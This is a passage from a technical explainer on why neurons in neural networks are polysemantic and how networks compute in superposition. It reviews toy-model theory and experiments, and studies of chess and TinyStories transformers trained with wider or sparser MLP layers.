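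The layer that computes every AND doesn't break the limit, even though the number of neurons it needs grows much more slowly than the square root of the number of ANDs. As Shi and colleagues explain, the limit applies to a network that must be able to perform any task from a large family, whereas computing every pair is one fixed task. Its weights don't need to record which pairs matter. But if the model is to use particular pairs, W_out or later layers have to pick them out, and that takes weights too. Which combinations of features matter in a language is largely arbitrary, so a language model has to store many such choices somewhere. The counting limit is therefore probably more relevant to a language model than the very small width of the all-pairs layer.

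### More active features and more layers

All these constructions depend heavily on how many features are present at once. Adler and Shavit extend theirs from two features to v, which increases the number of neurons by a factor proportional to v · 2^v · log m. Going from two features to ten multiplies v · 2^v by 1,280. With the 100 active features of the earlier synthetic example, v · 2^v would be about 10^32. Real networks may manage with far fewer neurons by accepting some errors, but these proofs don't show how many neurons they would need.

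Depth adds another difficulty because small errors in one layer's outputs become errors in the next layer's inputs. Hänni and colleagues show that a plane can separate "present" from "absent" for each of two features even when no MLP layer can make their AND separable in the same way. They therefore require every reading to be close to 0 or 1, and insert a correction layer after each layer of ANDs to bring the readings back towards these values.

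With such corrections, they estimate that a network can carry out many successive layers of logic on m features, with at most s present at each stage, if its width is proportional to

m^(2/3) · s²

up to logarithmic factors. For a fixed s, n neurons could then handle about n^1.5 features per layer of logic. If all the omitted factors were 1, this would be 170,000 features for 3,072 neurons. The result holds for all but a negligible fraction of inputs, and Shi and colleagues note that the published argument is a proof sketch with draft supporting material. Adler and Shavit's networks avoid the build-up of errors by rounding the outputs to exact values before the next stage.

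### Features that nobody computed on purpose

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes every AND of its inputs readable, again if few inputs are present. The AND of two inputs can be read by adding the activations of the neurons whose weights for the two have the same sign and subtracting those of the neurons whose weights have opposite signs.

To see why this works, suppose the weights are normally distributed with variance 1, there are no biases, and no other input is present. If both inputs are present at strength 1, the average activation is 0.80 in the same-sign group and 0.33 in the other group. If only one input is present, the average is 0.40 in both groups, so the difference between them is zero. The error from other inputs shrinks roughly like 1/√n, so a wider random layer makes more such features readable without training.

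Counting what a layer computes is difficult because a probe may detect "die in a German text" in the activations even though no later layer uses that combination. Hänni and colleagues suggest the same caution about features that sparse autoencoders find. A wider layer could make more features detectable without the model using any more of them. To show that the model relies on a feature, researchers have to change the feature and observe the effect on the model's behaviour.

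### Whether training finds shared computation

The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may not find them. Much of the evidence about training comes from a dispute over one small network. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced this network to test a method for decomposing weights. It has 50 ReLU neurons and has to output x_i + ReLU(x_i) for each of 100 rare features. A residual connection supplies the x_i term, so the neurons only have to compute the 100 ReLU functions. The trained network's loss was lower than if it had computed 50 of these functions perfectly and ignored the rest.

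Fifty neurons appeared to be computing more than 50 functions. But Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they called it compressed computation instead.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The residual connection stores the 100 features along random directions in 1,000 dimensions. Two such directions typically overlap by about 0.03, so each x_i arrives mixed with small amounts of the others. To correct this, the neurons have to produce

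ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a matrix that contains the overlaps with their signs reversed.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network did no better on rare features than one that ignored half of them. A network trained with the mixing lost its advantage as soon as they continued training it without the mixing. When they replaced M with random matrices, the advantage grew with the size of the entries up to about 0.03, then shrank. They could only partly explain how the network used the mixing, and Shi and colleagues point out that the curves come from single runs. Still, the network's low loss was not good evidence that it computed 100 functions with 50 neurons.

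In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) later removed the residual connection, so no mixing remained, and trained the network to output ReLU(x_i) alone. With the usual squared error, the network again computed half of the functions and ignored the others, but with the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well. Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.

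Higher powers favour sharing because they penalise large errors more relative to small ones. Suppose a network can either get one output right and have an error of 1 in another, or have an error of 0.8 in both. Under squared error, the losses are 1 and 1.28, so ignoring one output is better. Under the fourth power, they are 1 and 0.82, so spreading the error is better. With every power above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried, from 2.5 to 8, the network spread its error over all the features.

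In the network trained with the fourth-power loss, each feature activates a particular set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. Moving one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons always made the second feature the network's strongest output, which is good evidence that the sets of neurons identify the features. The network's fourth-power loss was about a 28th of what it would have been if it had computed 50 functions perfectly and ignored the rest. Its outputs were still not exact, because the network shrinks them by about a fifth on average to limit interference.

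They also built networks with sets of neurons chosen by hand. The best of these, with five neurons per feature and little overlap between sets, had a loss only 12 percent higher than the trained network's. Many assignments therefore work about equally well. If language models share neurons in this way, the combination of features that a neuron responds to may have no significance.

The resemblance to the random sets of Hänni and colleagues is close but not exact, since their theorem concerns ANDs of inputs that are 0 or 1. According to Shi and colleagues, a 2025 study by Adler, Alistarh and Shavit found that small networks trained on ANDs routed pairs of inputs to shared sets of neurons, as in Adler and Shavit's theoretical construction. The signs of the weights showed this routing.

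It is unclear which of these training results is the better guide to language models, whose training loss is neither a squared nor a fourth-power error. Networks can also share neurons under squared error, as the absolute-value networks did. This may be because those networks, unlike the ReLU-computing network, have a ReLU on their outputs that removes negative interference. In both tasks, the networks that shared neurons had too few to give every feature its own, so they had to either share neurons or neglect some features.

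## Why neurons can stay polysemantic when there are enough of them

Experiments with small networks show that a layer can have polysemantic neurons even when it has at least one neuron per feature, so a shortage of neurons isn't the only cause of polysemanticity. Some neurons come to represent two features because of their random initial weights. In other cases a polysemantic solution has just as low a loss as a monosemantic one, so training can end at either.

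### Accidental sharing

Before training, a network's weights are random, so each feature happens to affect one neuron slightly more than the rest. Suppose training strengthens this small lead until that neuron represents the feature, and suppose each of the n neurons is equally likely to be the one. A feature then has a neuron to itself only if the other m − 1 features all land elsewhere, which has probability

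(1 − 1/n)^(m−1) ≈ e^(−m/n)

For 512 features, the expected results are as follows.

| Neurons (n) | Neurons per feature | Features alone on their neuron | Neurons with two or more features | Neurons with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 | 37% | 135 | 188 |
| 2,048 | 4 | 78% | 54 | 1,595 |
| 8,192 | 16 | 94% | 15 | 7,696 |

With 512 features and 512 neurons, more than a third of the neurons represent no feature, while 135 others represent two or more. Adding neurons soon makes these collisions uncommon, but eliminating them takes a great many neurons. With m features and n neurons, there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs of features, and each pair shares a neuron with probability 1/n. For 512 features, the expected number of colliding pairs falls below one only when n exceeds about 131,000, or 255 neurons per feature. This is the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday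 more likely than not.

### How training keeps a collision

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues argue that training often doesn't separate features that collide at the start, even when a network has plenty of neurons. They describe the mechanism and an experiment in a preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*.

Their network is the storage network of Elhage and colleagues with three changes. It has at least as many hidden neurons as features, it has no biases, and training penalizes large activations. Each training input contains a single feature at strength 1. If w_i is the list of feature i's weights to the n neurons, the loss is

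Σ_i [ (1 − |w_i|²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(w_i · w_j)² + λ Σ_k |w_ik| ]

The first term is the error in the feature's own output, and the next sum is the error in the other outputs. The last sum is the penalty on activations, and λ sets its strength.

Leaving interference aside, and ignoring a constant factor, training changes a positive weight w_ik at the rate

(1 − |w_i|²) w_ik − λ

A weight therefore grows if it is larger than λ/(1 − |w_i|²) and shrinks if it is smaller. With λ = 0.01 and |w_i|² = 0.9, for instance, the threshold is 0.1, so a weight of 0.2 grows and a weight of 0.05 shrinks. As |w_i|² gets closer to 1, the threshold rises and more weights fall to zero, until the feature has a nonzero weight to only one neuron, usually the one that had the largest weight at the start.

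When two features have their largest weights on the same neuron, the signs of those weights determine whether both features can stay there. If the signs agree, the dot product w_i · w_j is positive, and each feature causes an error in the other's output. Training then shrinks both weights, and at least one feature loses its place on the neuron. If the signs differ, the two features form an opposite pair like those in the storage networks, and the ReLU on the output removes the error that training would otherwise correct. Lecomte and colleagues call this a benign collision.

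Half of all collisions should have opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is roughly

m(m − 1)/2 · 1/(2n) ≈ m²/(4n)

In experiments on networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, the number of polysemantic neurons followed this formula, including the factor of 4. The formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons for a network with 256 neurons and 4 for a network with 4,096.

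Eliminating every collision between m features takes roughly m² neurons, so Lecomte and colleagues conclude that adding neurons is not a realistic way to get rid of accidental polysemanticity. But most features can avoid collisions in a much narrower layer. Each polysemantic neuron represents two features, so with n neurons, the fraction of features that share one is about m/(2n), or 5 percent at ten neurons per feature. Lecomte and colleagues also suggest a remedy that doesn't require a wider layer from the start, which is to copy a polysemantic neuron, halve the output weights of both copies, add a little noise to their input weights and continue training. They hope that each copy will take over one of the two features, but they did not report testing this.

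### How far the accident depends on the set-up

The hidden neurons in this experiment have no nonlinearity, so they can represent one feature with positive values and another with negative ones. A ReLU neuron can't do this, but a gated neuron can. Lecomte and colleagues point out that sharing can be harmless in other ways. For example, if two features never occur in the same context, a later layer could use the context to determine which of them activated the neuron.

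In a comment published with the report, a reader objected that the training inputs never contain two features at once. If they did, the opposite activations would partly cancel, and the commenter expected that frequent cancellation would remove most or all of the polysemanticity. The reply was that most pairs of unrelated features very rarely occur together in practice, but that the effect of how often they do would be worth testing.

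A short calculation suggests that an established collision could survive inputs that contain both features. Suppose features i and j share a neuron, with weights 1 and −1, and j acquires a small weight ε to an unused neuron. The outputs depend on the weights only through dot products such as w_j · w_j, which change in proportion to ε², while the penalty on activations grows in proportion to ε. For a small enough ε, the penalty therefore outweighs any gain from separating the features, and training pushes the new weight back to zero. Inputs with both features could still prevent the collision earlier in training, when each feature has weights to many neurons.

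This result thus depends heavily on the penalty, and language models are not usually trained with one. But removing the penalty from this network wouldn't make its neurons monosemantic. Without it, rotating the hidden layer changes nothing, so the solutions include ones in which every neuron responds to nearly every feature.

Other parts of training may have similar effects. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* names noise in the neurons as another source of accidental polysemanticity. A review, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), mentions correlations in the data, as well as dropout, a training method that switches off neurons at random. With dropout, a network benefits from representing each feature in several neurons, since any one of them may be switched off. If every feature occupies several neurons, a layer needs several times as many neurons before its features stop sharing them.

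Nobody knows how much of the polysemanticity in language models is accidental. Comparing training runs wouldn't answer this, because the mix of features in each neuron could differ between random seeds whether or not the polysemanticity is accidental.

### Why next-token prediction can favour shared neurons

The experiments so far measure squared error, but language models are trained with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token. Bricken and colleagues argue that this loss can favour polysemantic neurons even without superposition.

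Their example has four equally likely contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and for each state it can output any set of probabilities. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty when it fires and otherwise gives each of the other three tokens a probability of 1/3. The loss is ¾ ln 3. If the neuron fires for A and B, the model gives each of two tokens a probability of 1/2 in either state, and the loss is ln 2. The table also gives the squared error, summed over the four token probabilities.

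| The neuron fires for | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.386 | 0.75 |
| A | 0.824 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.693 | 0.50 |

Under cross-entropy, the polysemantic neuron is better. A general formula shows why. With K equally likely contexts and a neuron that fires for a share q of them, the loss is

ln K − H(q), where H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

H(q) is the information in the neuron's state, and it is largest when the neuron fires half the time. With 1,000 contexts, a neuron that fires for only one of them lowers the loss by 0.008 nats, while a neuron that fires for any 500 of them lowers it by 0.693 nats. The formula gives the same reduction whether or not those 500 contexts have anything in common.

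Under squared error, a group of k equally common contexts that the model can't tell apart has an error of 1 − 1/k. The average over all K contexts is 1 − (number of groups)/K, which depends only on the number of groups, so the two kinds of neuron tie. Bricken and colleagues note that squared error can also be lower for the monosemantic solution, depending on how important the features are. Unequal frequencies can have the same effect. If A occurs 30 percent of the time and the other three contexts are equally common, squared error is lower with a neuron for A alone (0.467 against 0.496), but cross-entropy is still lower with one for A and B (0.689 against 0.769). Once A occurs more than 40 percent of the time, cross-entropy is also lower with the neuron for A alone.

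Bricken and colleagues use this example to explain why they still found polysemantic neurons in their models with only one active neuron at a time, even though that restriction eliminates superposition. They concluded that changing the architecture can't produce a fully monosemantic language model.

If only one neuron is active at a time, a layer of n neurons can sort contexts into at most n groups. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely contexts, each with its own next token, and 500 neurons. Assigning 20 contexts to each neuron gives a loss of ln 20, or 3.0. Giving 499 neurons one context each and leaving the other 9,501 to the last neuron gives a loss of 8.7, only slightly better than the 9.2 of a model that ignores the context. Making every neuron polysemantic gives a much lower loss here because there are too few neurons. With 10,000 neurons, the loss would be zero only if every context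 had its own neuron. The example therefore explains why sparse activations alone don't make neurons monosemantic, but it explains less about layers that have enough neurons.

### Different codes with the same loss

The picture changes if several neurons can fire together. Two on-off neurons have four joint states, one for each context in the example:

| Context | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
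| A | on | on |
| B | on | off |
| C | off | on |
| D | off | off |

If the model scores each next token by how many neurons match its context's row, and multiplies the scores by a large enough number, it can bring the loss as close to zero as we like. Both neurons are polysemantic, since each fires for two contexts. Two monosemantic neurons, one for A and one for B, would leave C and D indistinguishable and give a loss of ½ ln 2, or 0.347.

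A third neuron makes a monosemantic code possible. Three neurons can fire for A, B and C respectively and all stay off for D, which also brings the loss to zero. But this only matches the polysemantic code's loss, which can't go lower. A fourth neuron could fire only for D, but the loss would still be zero.

Polysemantic codes also greatly outnumber monosemantic ones. Three on-off neurons have eight joint states, so there are 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 ways to give the four contexts different states, all of which allow zero loss. Only 24 of these codes are monosemantic, meaning that each neuron fires for at most one context. With four neurons, 264 of the 43,680 codes are monosemantic, so the share falls from 1.4 to 0.6 percent. These counts show that a larger layer has more room for polysemantic solutions as well as for monosemantic ones, but they don't predict how often training finds each kind,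 because training doesn't choose codes at random.

The two-neuron code is polysemantic even though it doesn't fit many sparse features into too few directions. A forum post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, lists two ways this can happen besides rotating the features. The network may represent features nonlinearly, or it may use a compositional code that has no separate features.

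A penalty on activity would break the tie in favor of the monosemantic code. The code in the table has an average of one neuron on per input, while the code in which three neurons stand for A, B and C averages 0.75, the lowest possible for four different states. A mild penalty can therefore select the monosemantic code without raising the prediction loss, provided there are enough neurons. Even a strict limit on activity can't do this when there are too few, as in the extreme experiment of Bricken and colleagues.

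### Adding neurons while the input stays the same

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained networks in which they could vary the number of neurons separately from the number of input dimensions and the number of features. There are 512 features. Each is present with probability 1/64, at a random strength between 0 and 1, so about eight are present at a time. A fixed random matrix P compresses the list of features f into 64 numbers, much as a residual stream would have to, and the network has to recover the original list:

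x = P f

y = W_2 · ReLU(W_1 x + b)

Here d is 64, m is 512 and the experimenters choose n. A layer with one neuron per feature has a width ratio of 8.

To score a neuron, Jermyn and colleagues present each feature alone at strength 1 and divide the neuron's strongest response by the sum of all its responses:

r_i = max_j h_i(F_j) / Σ_j max(0, h_i(F_j))

F_j is the input with only feature j, and h_i is the activation of neuron i. A tiny constant in the denominator, omitted here, prevents division by zero for neurons that never fire. A neuron that responds equally to two features and to no others scores 0.5. A neuron counts as monosemantic if its score is above 0.999, so it fails if it responds to a second feature even 0.2 percent as strongly as to its main one. The test is lenient in one respect, since it presents one feature at a time, and a combination of features might activate a neuron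 that none of them activates alone.

With 1,024 neurons, twice the number of features, networks trained at different learning rates ended with the same loss but very different neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons with scores between 0.9 and 0.999. At low learning rates, many neurons fired for most of the features. The researchers could not explain how these highly polysemantic networks do the task. They tentatively concluded that the solutions lie in separate basins, meaning that a network can't move from one to another without its loss rising on the way. If a path of constant loss connected the solutions, they would have expected the number of monosemantic neurons to keep changing after the loss levelled off.

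### Selecting the monosemantic solution

Monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which keep interference from activating them, while polysemantic neurons had positive ones. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started the biases at about −1 to steer training towards monosemantic neurons. At first this prevents every neuron from firing and the weights get no gradient, so they let the biases decay slowly towards zero until the neurons began to fire. They switched the decay off for the second half of training, so the final networks minimize the ordinary loss.

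With negative initial biases, networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with a loss about as low as before. The exact initial value hardly mattered as long as it was more negative than the typical input to a neuron, about −0.125 for these networks. Penalizing activations during training could make the neurons about as monosemantic, but with a slightly higher loss. Negative initial biases also worked when some features were much rarer than others, and with GELU in place of ReLU, though GELU required choosing the biases more carefully.

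Jermyn and colleagues then varied the number of neurons, starting from 16. The loss fell until there was about one neuron per feature, then levelled off. The number of monosemantic neurons kept rising beyond that point, but their share of all neurons peaked at one neuron per feature. The researchers suspect that longer training would have raised the share in the widest networks.

Whether monosemantic neurons were an advantage also depended on the number of neurons. With up to 128 neurons, starting the biases negative made no difference to the loss. With 256 to 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks did slightly worse, and with more than 512 they did better. A network with plentiful neurons and ordinary initial biases can still end up sharing neurons between features, even though this somewhat hurts its performance.

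Training time also matters. When features differed in frequency, the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising long after the loss appeared to level off, probably because the network was still learning the rarest features, which contribute almost nothing to the average loss. Someone who stopped training when the loss flattened would underestimate how monosemantic a wide layer can become.

### What the remaining neurons do

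Even the most monosemantic networks kept a group of neurons that responded to a large share of the features. Their number hardly depended on the learning rate but closely tracked the input dimension d. There were 33 such neurons when d was 32, 65 when it was 64, and 130 when it was 128.

Jermyn and colleagues found that these neurons' positive biases keep them in the range where ReLU changes nothing, so together they act almost like a plain matrix. This matrix raises the output for each feature by roughly a tenth of the feature's strength. The increase helps because a weak signal might come from a feature that is present, so the best guess is slightly above zero. The neurons' input is a vector of d numbers, so the matrix has rank at most d, and about d neurons are enough. The researchers could not explain the extra one or two neurons.

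Widening the layer can't make these neurons monosemantic, because their task involves all the features at once, but it makes them a smaller share of the layer. When d is 64, they are 13 percent of 512 neurons and 6 percent of 1,024. A transformer may need fewer of them than this toy network, because its residual stream carries the input past the MLP layer unchanged and the toy network has no such bypass.

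The networks used other spare neurons to improve their estimates of features that already had a neuron. A single ReLU neuron can stay at zero until the apparent strength of its feature reaches about 0.4, which filters out most interference, and then rise in a straight line. This line underestimates some strengths and overestimates others. A second neuron for the same feature adds another bend, so the output rises steeply once the feature is probably present, then follows its true strength closely from about 0.8 upwards, where interference is unlikely to explain the signal. Two neurons for the same feature are therefore not necessarily redundant, and a wide layer may use some neurons to make its estimates more precise while others remain polysemantic.

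### When the input is the limit

A layer can have twice as many neurons as features and still end up with almost no monosemantic ones. Jermyn and colleagues found this when they kept n at 1,024 and made the features more common. Monosemantic neurons gradually disappeared, starting when about 16 features were present at a time, a quarter of the number of input dimensions. By about 128, twice the number of dimensions, hardly any were left. The neurons can't separate features that the 64 input dimensions no longer distinguish.

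Whether more monosemantic networks do better depends on the task. When the researchers trained networks with 2,048 neurons to output the absolute values of the same compressed features, more monosemantic networks had a lower loss rather than an equal one. But starting with negative biases wasn't always enough to reach those solutions, which also required either a high learning rate or a slower decay of the biases. A network with enough neurons can therefore remain polysemantic even when a monosemantic solution would have a lower loss.

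Bricken and colleagues, including Jermyn, later wrote that experiments on more realistic tasks suggested the equal loss was specific to the original task. They did not expect such interventions to produce fully monosemantic language models. The toy result still shows that the loss does not always determine how monosemantic a network is, but making a language model's neurons monosemantic might increase its loss.

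Jermyn and colleagues also tried to reduce the computation needed for extra neurons by connecting each one to only a random selection of inputs and outputs. Even moderately sparse connections raised the loss so much that an ordinary layer did better for the same amount of computation. By contrast, *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) reports that spreading a fixed number of nonzero weights over more neurons reduces interference and improves accuracy when interference is what limits the network.

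A simplified count shows how this could work. If E connections link features to n neurons, each neuron has about E/n connections, so about (E/n)²/2 pairs of features share it. The total for the layer is about E²/(2n), so doubling the number of neurons with E fixed halves the number of shared pairs. The count doesn't show whether the remaining connections are enough for the task, and the two results may differ on this point.

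### More than a hundred neurons per cluster

In the networks of Jermyn and colleagues, neurons have to disentangle features that are compressed in the input. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) studies an easier case, with far more neurons than the data seem to require. Each input belongs to exactly one of 25 clusters, and the network has 4,096 hidden neurons, or about 164 per cluster.

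Each input has 60 coordinates. Coordinate c averages 1 in cluster c and 0 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.125, so the input's cluster is easy to identify. In cluster c, the correct output depends on coordinate 25 + c through a curve such as a sine or a cubic. Training provides no cluster labels, so the network has to identify the cluster from the input and apply the right curve to the right coordinate.

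Abedsoltan and colleagues measured two things. A neuron is specialized if its reading vector w lies mostly in the plane of the two coordinates that matter for one cluster:

S = √( w_c² + w_(25+c)² ) / |w| ≥ 0.9

For gated neurons, both reading vectors must meet this condition for the same cluster. A specialized neuron is also monosemantic if more than half of its activation energy comes from that cluster. A neuron's activation energy for a cluster is its average squared activation on that cluster's inputs, and the score M is the energy for the neuron's own cluster divided by the sum over all 25 clusters.

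They counted only active neurons, defined as the smallest group that accounts for 99.9 percent of the neurons' total importance. The table below shows results for four activation functions, averaged over three runs. The last column is the product of the two before it. ReGLU is the gated layer with ReLU as f.

| Activation function | Active neurons | Specialized, % of active | Monosemantic, % of specialized | Both, % of active |
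|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7 | 65.7 | 10 |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7 | 45.7 | 36 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3 | 95.6 | 42 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7 | 71.8 | 41 |

Abedsoltan and colleagues emphasize how many neurons specialize, since random weights would produce almost none. But with 164 neurons for each cluster, 84 percent of the active ReLU neurons fall short of the threshold for specialization. These neurons aren't necessarily all polysemantic, because the researchers measured monosemanticity only for specialized neurons, and a neuron with a score of 0.85 might still fire mainly for one cluster. Even so, having many neurons per cluster did not lead the network to dedicate most of them to single clusters.

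The percentages are based on very different numbers of neurons, because the ReLU network used nearly all of its neurons, while the others used between 6 and 11 percent of theirs and left the rest almost unused. The ReLU network had about 400 neurons that were both specialized and monosemantic, compared with roughly 170 for ReGLU, 150 for GELU and 100 for SwiGLU. It seems to have spread the rest of the task over thousands of less specialized neurons.

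### Specialized neurons that fire for other clusters

A neuron can read exactly the right coordinates for its cluster and still fire mostly on inputs from other clusters. Coordinate 25 + c determines the output only in cluster c, but it varies just as much in every other cluster. For example, a ReLU neuron without a bias that reads coordinate c with weight 0.6 and coordinate 25 + c with weight 0.8 is perfectly specialized (S = 1). In the other 24 clusters, coordinate 25 + c is positive half the time, and when it is, it usually activates the neuron. Each of these clusters contributes less energy than cluster c, but there are so many that M is only about 0.11.

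If the weights change to 0.95 and 0.31 and the neuron gets a bias of −0.6, it is as specialized as before, but it rarely fires unless the value of coordinate c marks the input as part of its cluster, and M rises to about 0.9. The alignment of the weights is the same for both neurons, and the difference comes from the bias and the size of the weight on each coordinate.

In a gated neuron, the gate can read coordinate c with a bias of −0.5, so that it opens for cluster c and closes for the rest, while the other reading vector handles coordinate 25 + c. With ReGLU, a closed gate outputs exactly zero, which probably explains why nearly all the specialized ReGLU neurons were monosemantic. SwiGLU's gate function is not exactly zero at any finite negative input. It gives 0.31 at +0.5 and −0.19 at −0.5, so with these weights the 24 other clusters together would contribute most of the energy. With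 weights ten times as large, the values would be about 5 and −0.03, and the other clusters' contribution would be negligible. SwiGLU neurons can therefore be monosemantic, but only if training makes the gate weights large enough.

Abedsoltan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 clusters and only 40 input coordinates. Each cluster's output depended on a random direction in a 20-dimensional space, so the directions had to overlap. Of the active ReLU neurons, 22 percent were specialized, and 99.5 percent of those were monosemantic. The two experiments also differ in how the clusters are arranged, so the rise can't be attributed to the overlap. The result does show that neurons can be monosemantic when directions overlap, at least when no input belongs to two clusters. ReGLU again did well, with 75 percent specialized and 99 percent of those monosemantic, while the figures for SwiGLU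 were 40 and 69 percent.

A theorem in the same paper describes how specialization can begin. Abedsoltan and colleagues consider a ReLU network with K clusters and extremely small initial weights. They prove that early in training, every neuron turns towards the plane of a single cluster, and that each neuron's cluster is random and independent of the others. To give every cluster at least one neuron with probability 1 − η, it is enough to have

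n ≥ K ln(K/η)

For 25 clusters and a probability of 99 percent, this is 196 neurons. In the theorem, each neuron settles on one cluster, so several neurons may settle on the same cluster, but no neuron is divided between two. In the experiment of Lecomte and colleagues, each feature settled on one neuron instead, so two features could end up sharing a neuron.

In the experiments, not every neuron in a wide ReLU layer was specialized, as they all would be if that stage lasted. The theorem covers only the beginning of training, when the weights are so small that the neurons hardly affect one another, and it describes the direction of their weights, not which inputs activate them. The trained networks had larger initial weights and many more steps in which neurons could adjust to each other's output. Whichever of these differences matters most, a neuron that aligns with one cluster early in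 training evidently may not have a single meaning at the end.

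## Language models trained with wider MLP layers

Toy networks with spare neurons can end up either monosemantic or polysemantic, so they don't show which happens in a transformer trained on real sequences. Two groups have trained small transformers with MLP layers of different widths, one on chess games and the other on children's stories, and scored the neurons. Wider layers scored better in both studies, but the two scores measure different things. In the story models, limiting the number of active neurons helped more than adding neurons.

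### Chess models

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, trained eight-layer models similar to GPT-2 on 16 million games from the chess site Lichess. A model reads a game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predicts the next character. Chess makes a good test because the moves so far determine where every piece stands, which gives researchers a known list of features to look for. Each board property is the presence of a certain kind of piece on a certain square, such as a white knight on f3. The 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares give 768 properties.

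Their score, called coverage, treats each neuron in the sixth layer as a detector that reports a property whenever its activation exceeds some fraction of its maximum. Precision is the share of these reports that are correct, and recall is the share of the property's occurrences that the neuron reports. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

For each property, Yang and colleagues take the neuron and threshold with the highest F1. Coverage is the average of these scores over all properties.

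They kept d at 512 and trained models with width ratios of 2, 4, 8 and 16, which gave 1,024 to 8,192 neurons per layer. Coverage rose with width and reached 0.53 at a ratio of 16. For comparison, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on the residual stream of the model with a ratio of 4, and the autoencoder's coverage was 0.45. Making the whole model wider at a fixed ratio of 4 also raised coverage, but by less for the same number of parameters.

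The comparison with the autoencoder is uneven because the wide layer has 8,192 candidates for each property and the autoencoder has 4,096. A rough count of the weights also gives about 75 million for the wide model and 29 million for the narrower model plus one autoencoder, although Yang and colleagues describe the total number of parameters as similar.

### The best neuron and the typical neuron

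Coverage can rise even if the typical neuron doesn't change, because a wider layer has more neurons from which to pick the best. Suppose that at every width, one neuron in 2,000 detects any given property with an F1 of 0.8, and that without such a detector the best F1 is 0.2. Then 38 percent of the neurons (768/2,000) are detectors for a single property, however wide the layer is. The probability that a layer of n neurons has a detector for a given property is

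1 − (1 − 1/2000)^n

This is 40 percent for 1,024 neurons and 98 percent for 8,192. Coverage would therefore rise from 0.44 to 0.79, although the share of monosemantic neurons stayed the same.

The comparison between widening the MLP layer and widening the whole model has the same problem. A model with d = 512 and a ratio of 16 has about as many weights as one with d = 887 and a ratio of 4, but it has 8,192 neurons per layer instead of about 3,550. The first model's higher coverage may come partly from having more than twice as many candidate neurons.

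*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares autoencoders with between 1 and 64 times as many units as their input has dimensions. The best monosemanticity scores rose with width, while the average stayed similar. Researchers could check whether the same is true of the chess models by computing coverage for random sets of 1,024 neurons from the widest layer. If these sets did no better than the layer with only 1,024 neurons, the whole gain would come from having more neurons to choose from.

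On average, even the best neurons in the widest chess model are far from perfect detectors. If a neuron is active at every occurrence of a property and has an F1 of 0.53, its precision is only 0.36, so the property is absent almost two-thirds of the time the neuron is active. A high F1 is also easy to reach for common properties. If a property holds in 60 percent of positions, a neuron that is always active has an F1 of 0.75 for it.

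Coverage also depends on training time. It kept rising after the validation loss had levelled off, as the number of monosemantic neurons did in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues. Further training raised the coverage of one ordinary model from 0.356 to 0.377.

### Fewer active neurons in the chess models

Yang and colleagues also made activations sparser, either by replacing GELU with ReLU or by keeping only the k largest activations. The number of neurons stayed the same, so higher coverage couldn't come from having more neurons to choose from. Sparser layers usually had higher coverage, and the gain was larger in larger models, but the sparsest layers didn't always have the highest coverage.

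A likely reason is that many board properties hold at the same time. A game starts with 32 pieces on the board, so 32 of the 768 properties are true. If a layer can have only 16 active neurons, at least half of those 32 can't have an active neuron of their own. With such a strict limit, neurons would have to represent combinations of pieces, or the layer would have to leave some pieces out.

One of the researchers' comparisons goes against the general trend. Among models with 4,096 neurons per layer, the GELU model had a coverage of 0.356 and the sparser ReLU model had 0.312. When the researchers tried to reconstruct the board using only neurons with a precision of at least 95 percent for some property, the average F1 was 0.608 with GELU and 0.581 with ReLU. Changing the activation function so that more activations are zero therefore doesn't reliably make neurons easier to interpret.

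A gated model with GeGLU did worse on both measures, scoring 0.255 for coverage and 0.394 for reconstruction. The scoring method may explain part of the gap, because coverage doesn't count a gated neuron's strong negative activations.

### Models trained on children's stories

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, varied the width and the number of active neurons separately. They trained 35 models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. Each model has five layers and a residual stream with d = 256, and its MLP layers compute

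y = W_out · TopK(ReLU(W_in · x))

where TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero. The researchers crossed seven width ratios (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) with five limits on activity (k = 8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit). The layers have between 256 and 16,384 neurons, and each model was trained on about 4.9 billion tokens.

Each model was scored on 100 neurons picked at random. For each neuron, GPT-4o-mini read the passages that activated it most and wrote a description. It then used the description to judge which of 20 new passages activate the neuron. The score is the share of correct judgements, and half of the new passages do activate the neuron, so guessing gives 0.5. Because the neurons are a random sample, the score describes the typical neuron and doesn't rise just because a wider layer has more neurons to choose from.

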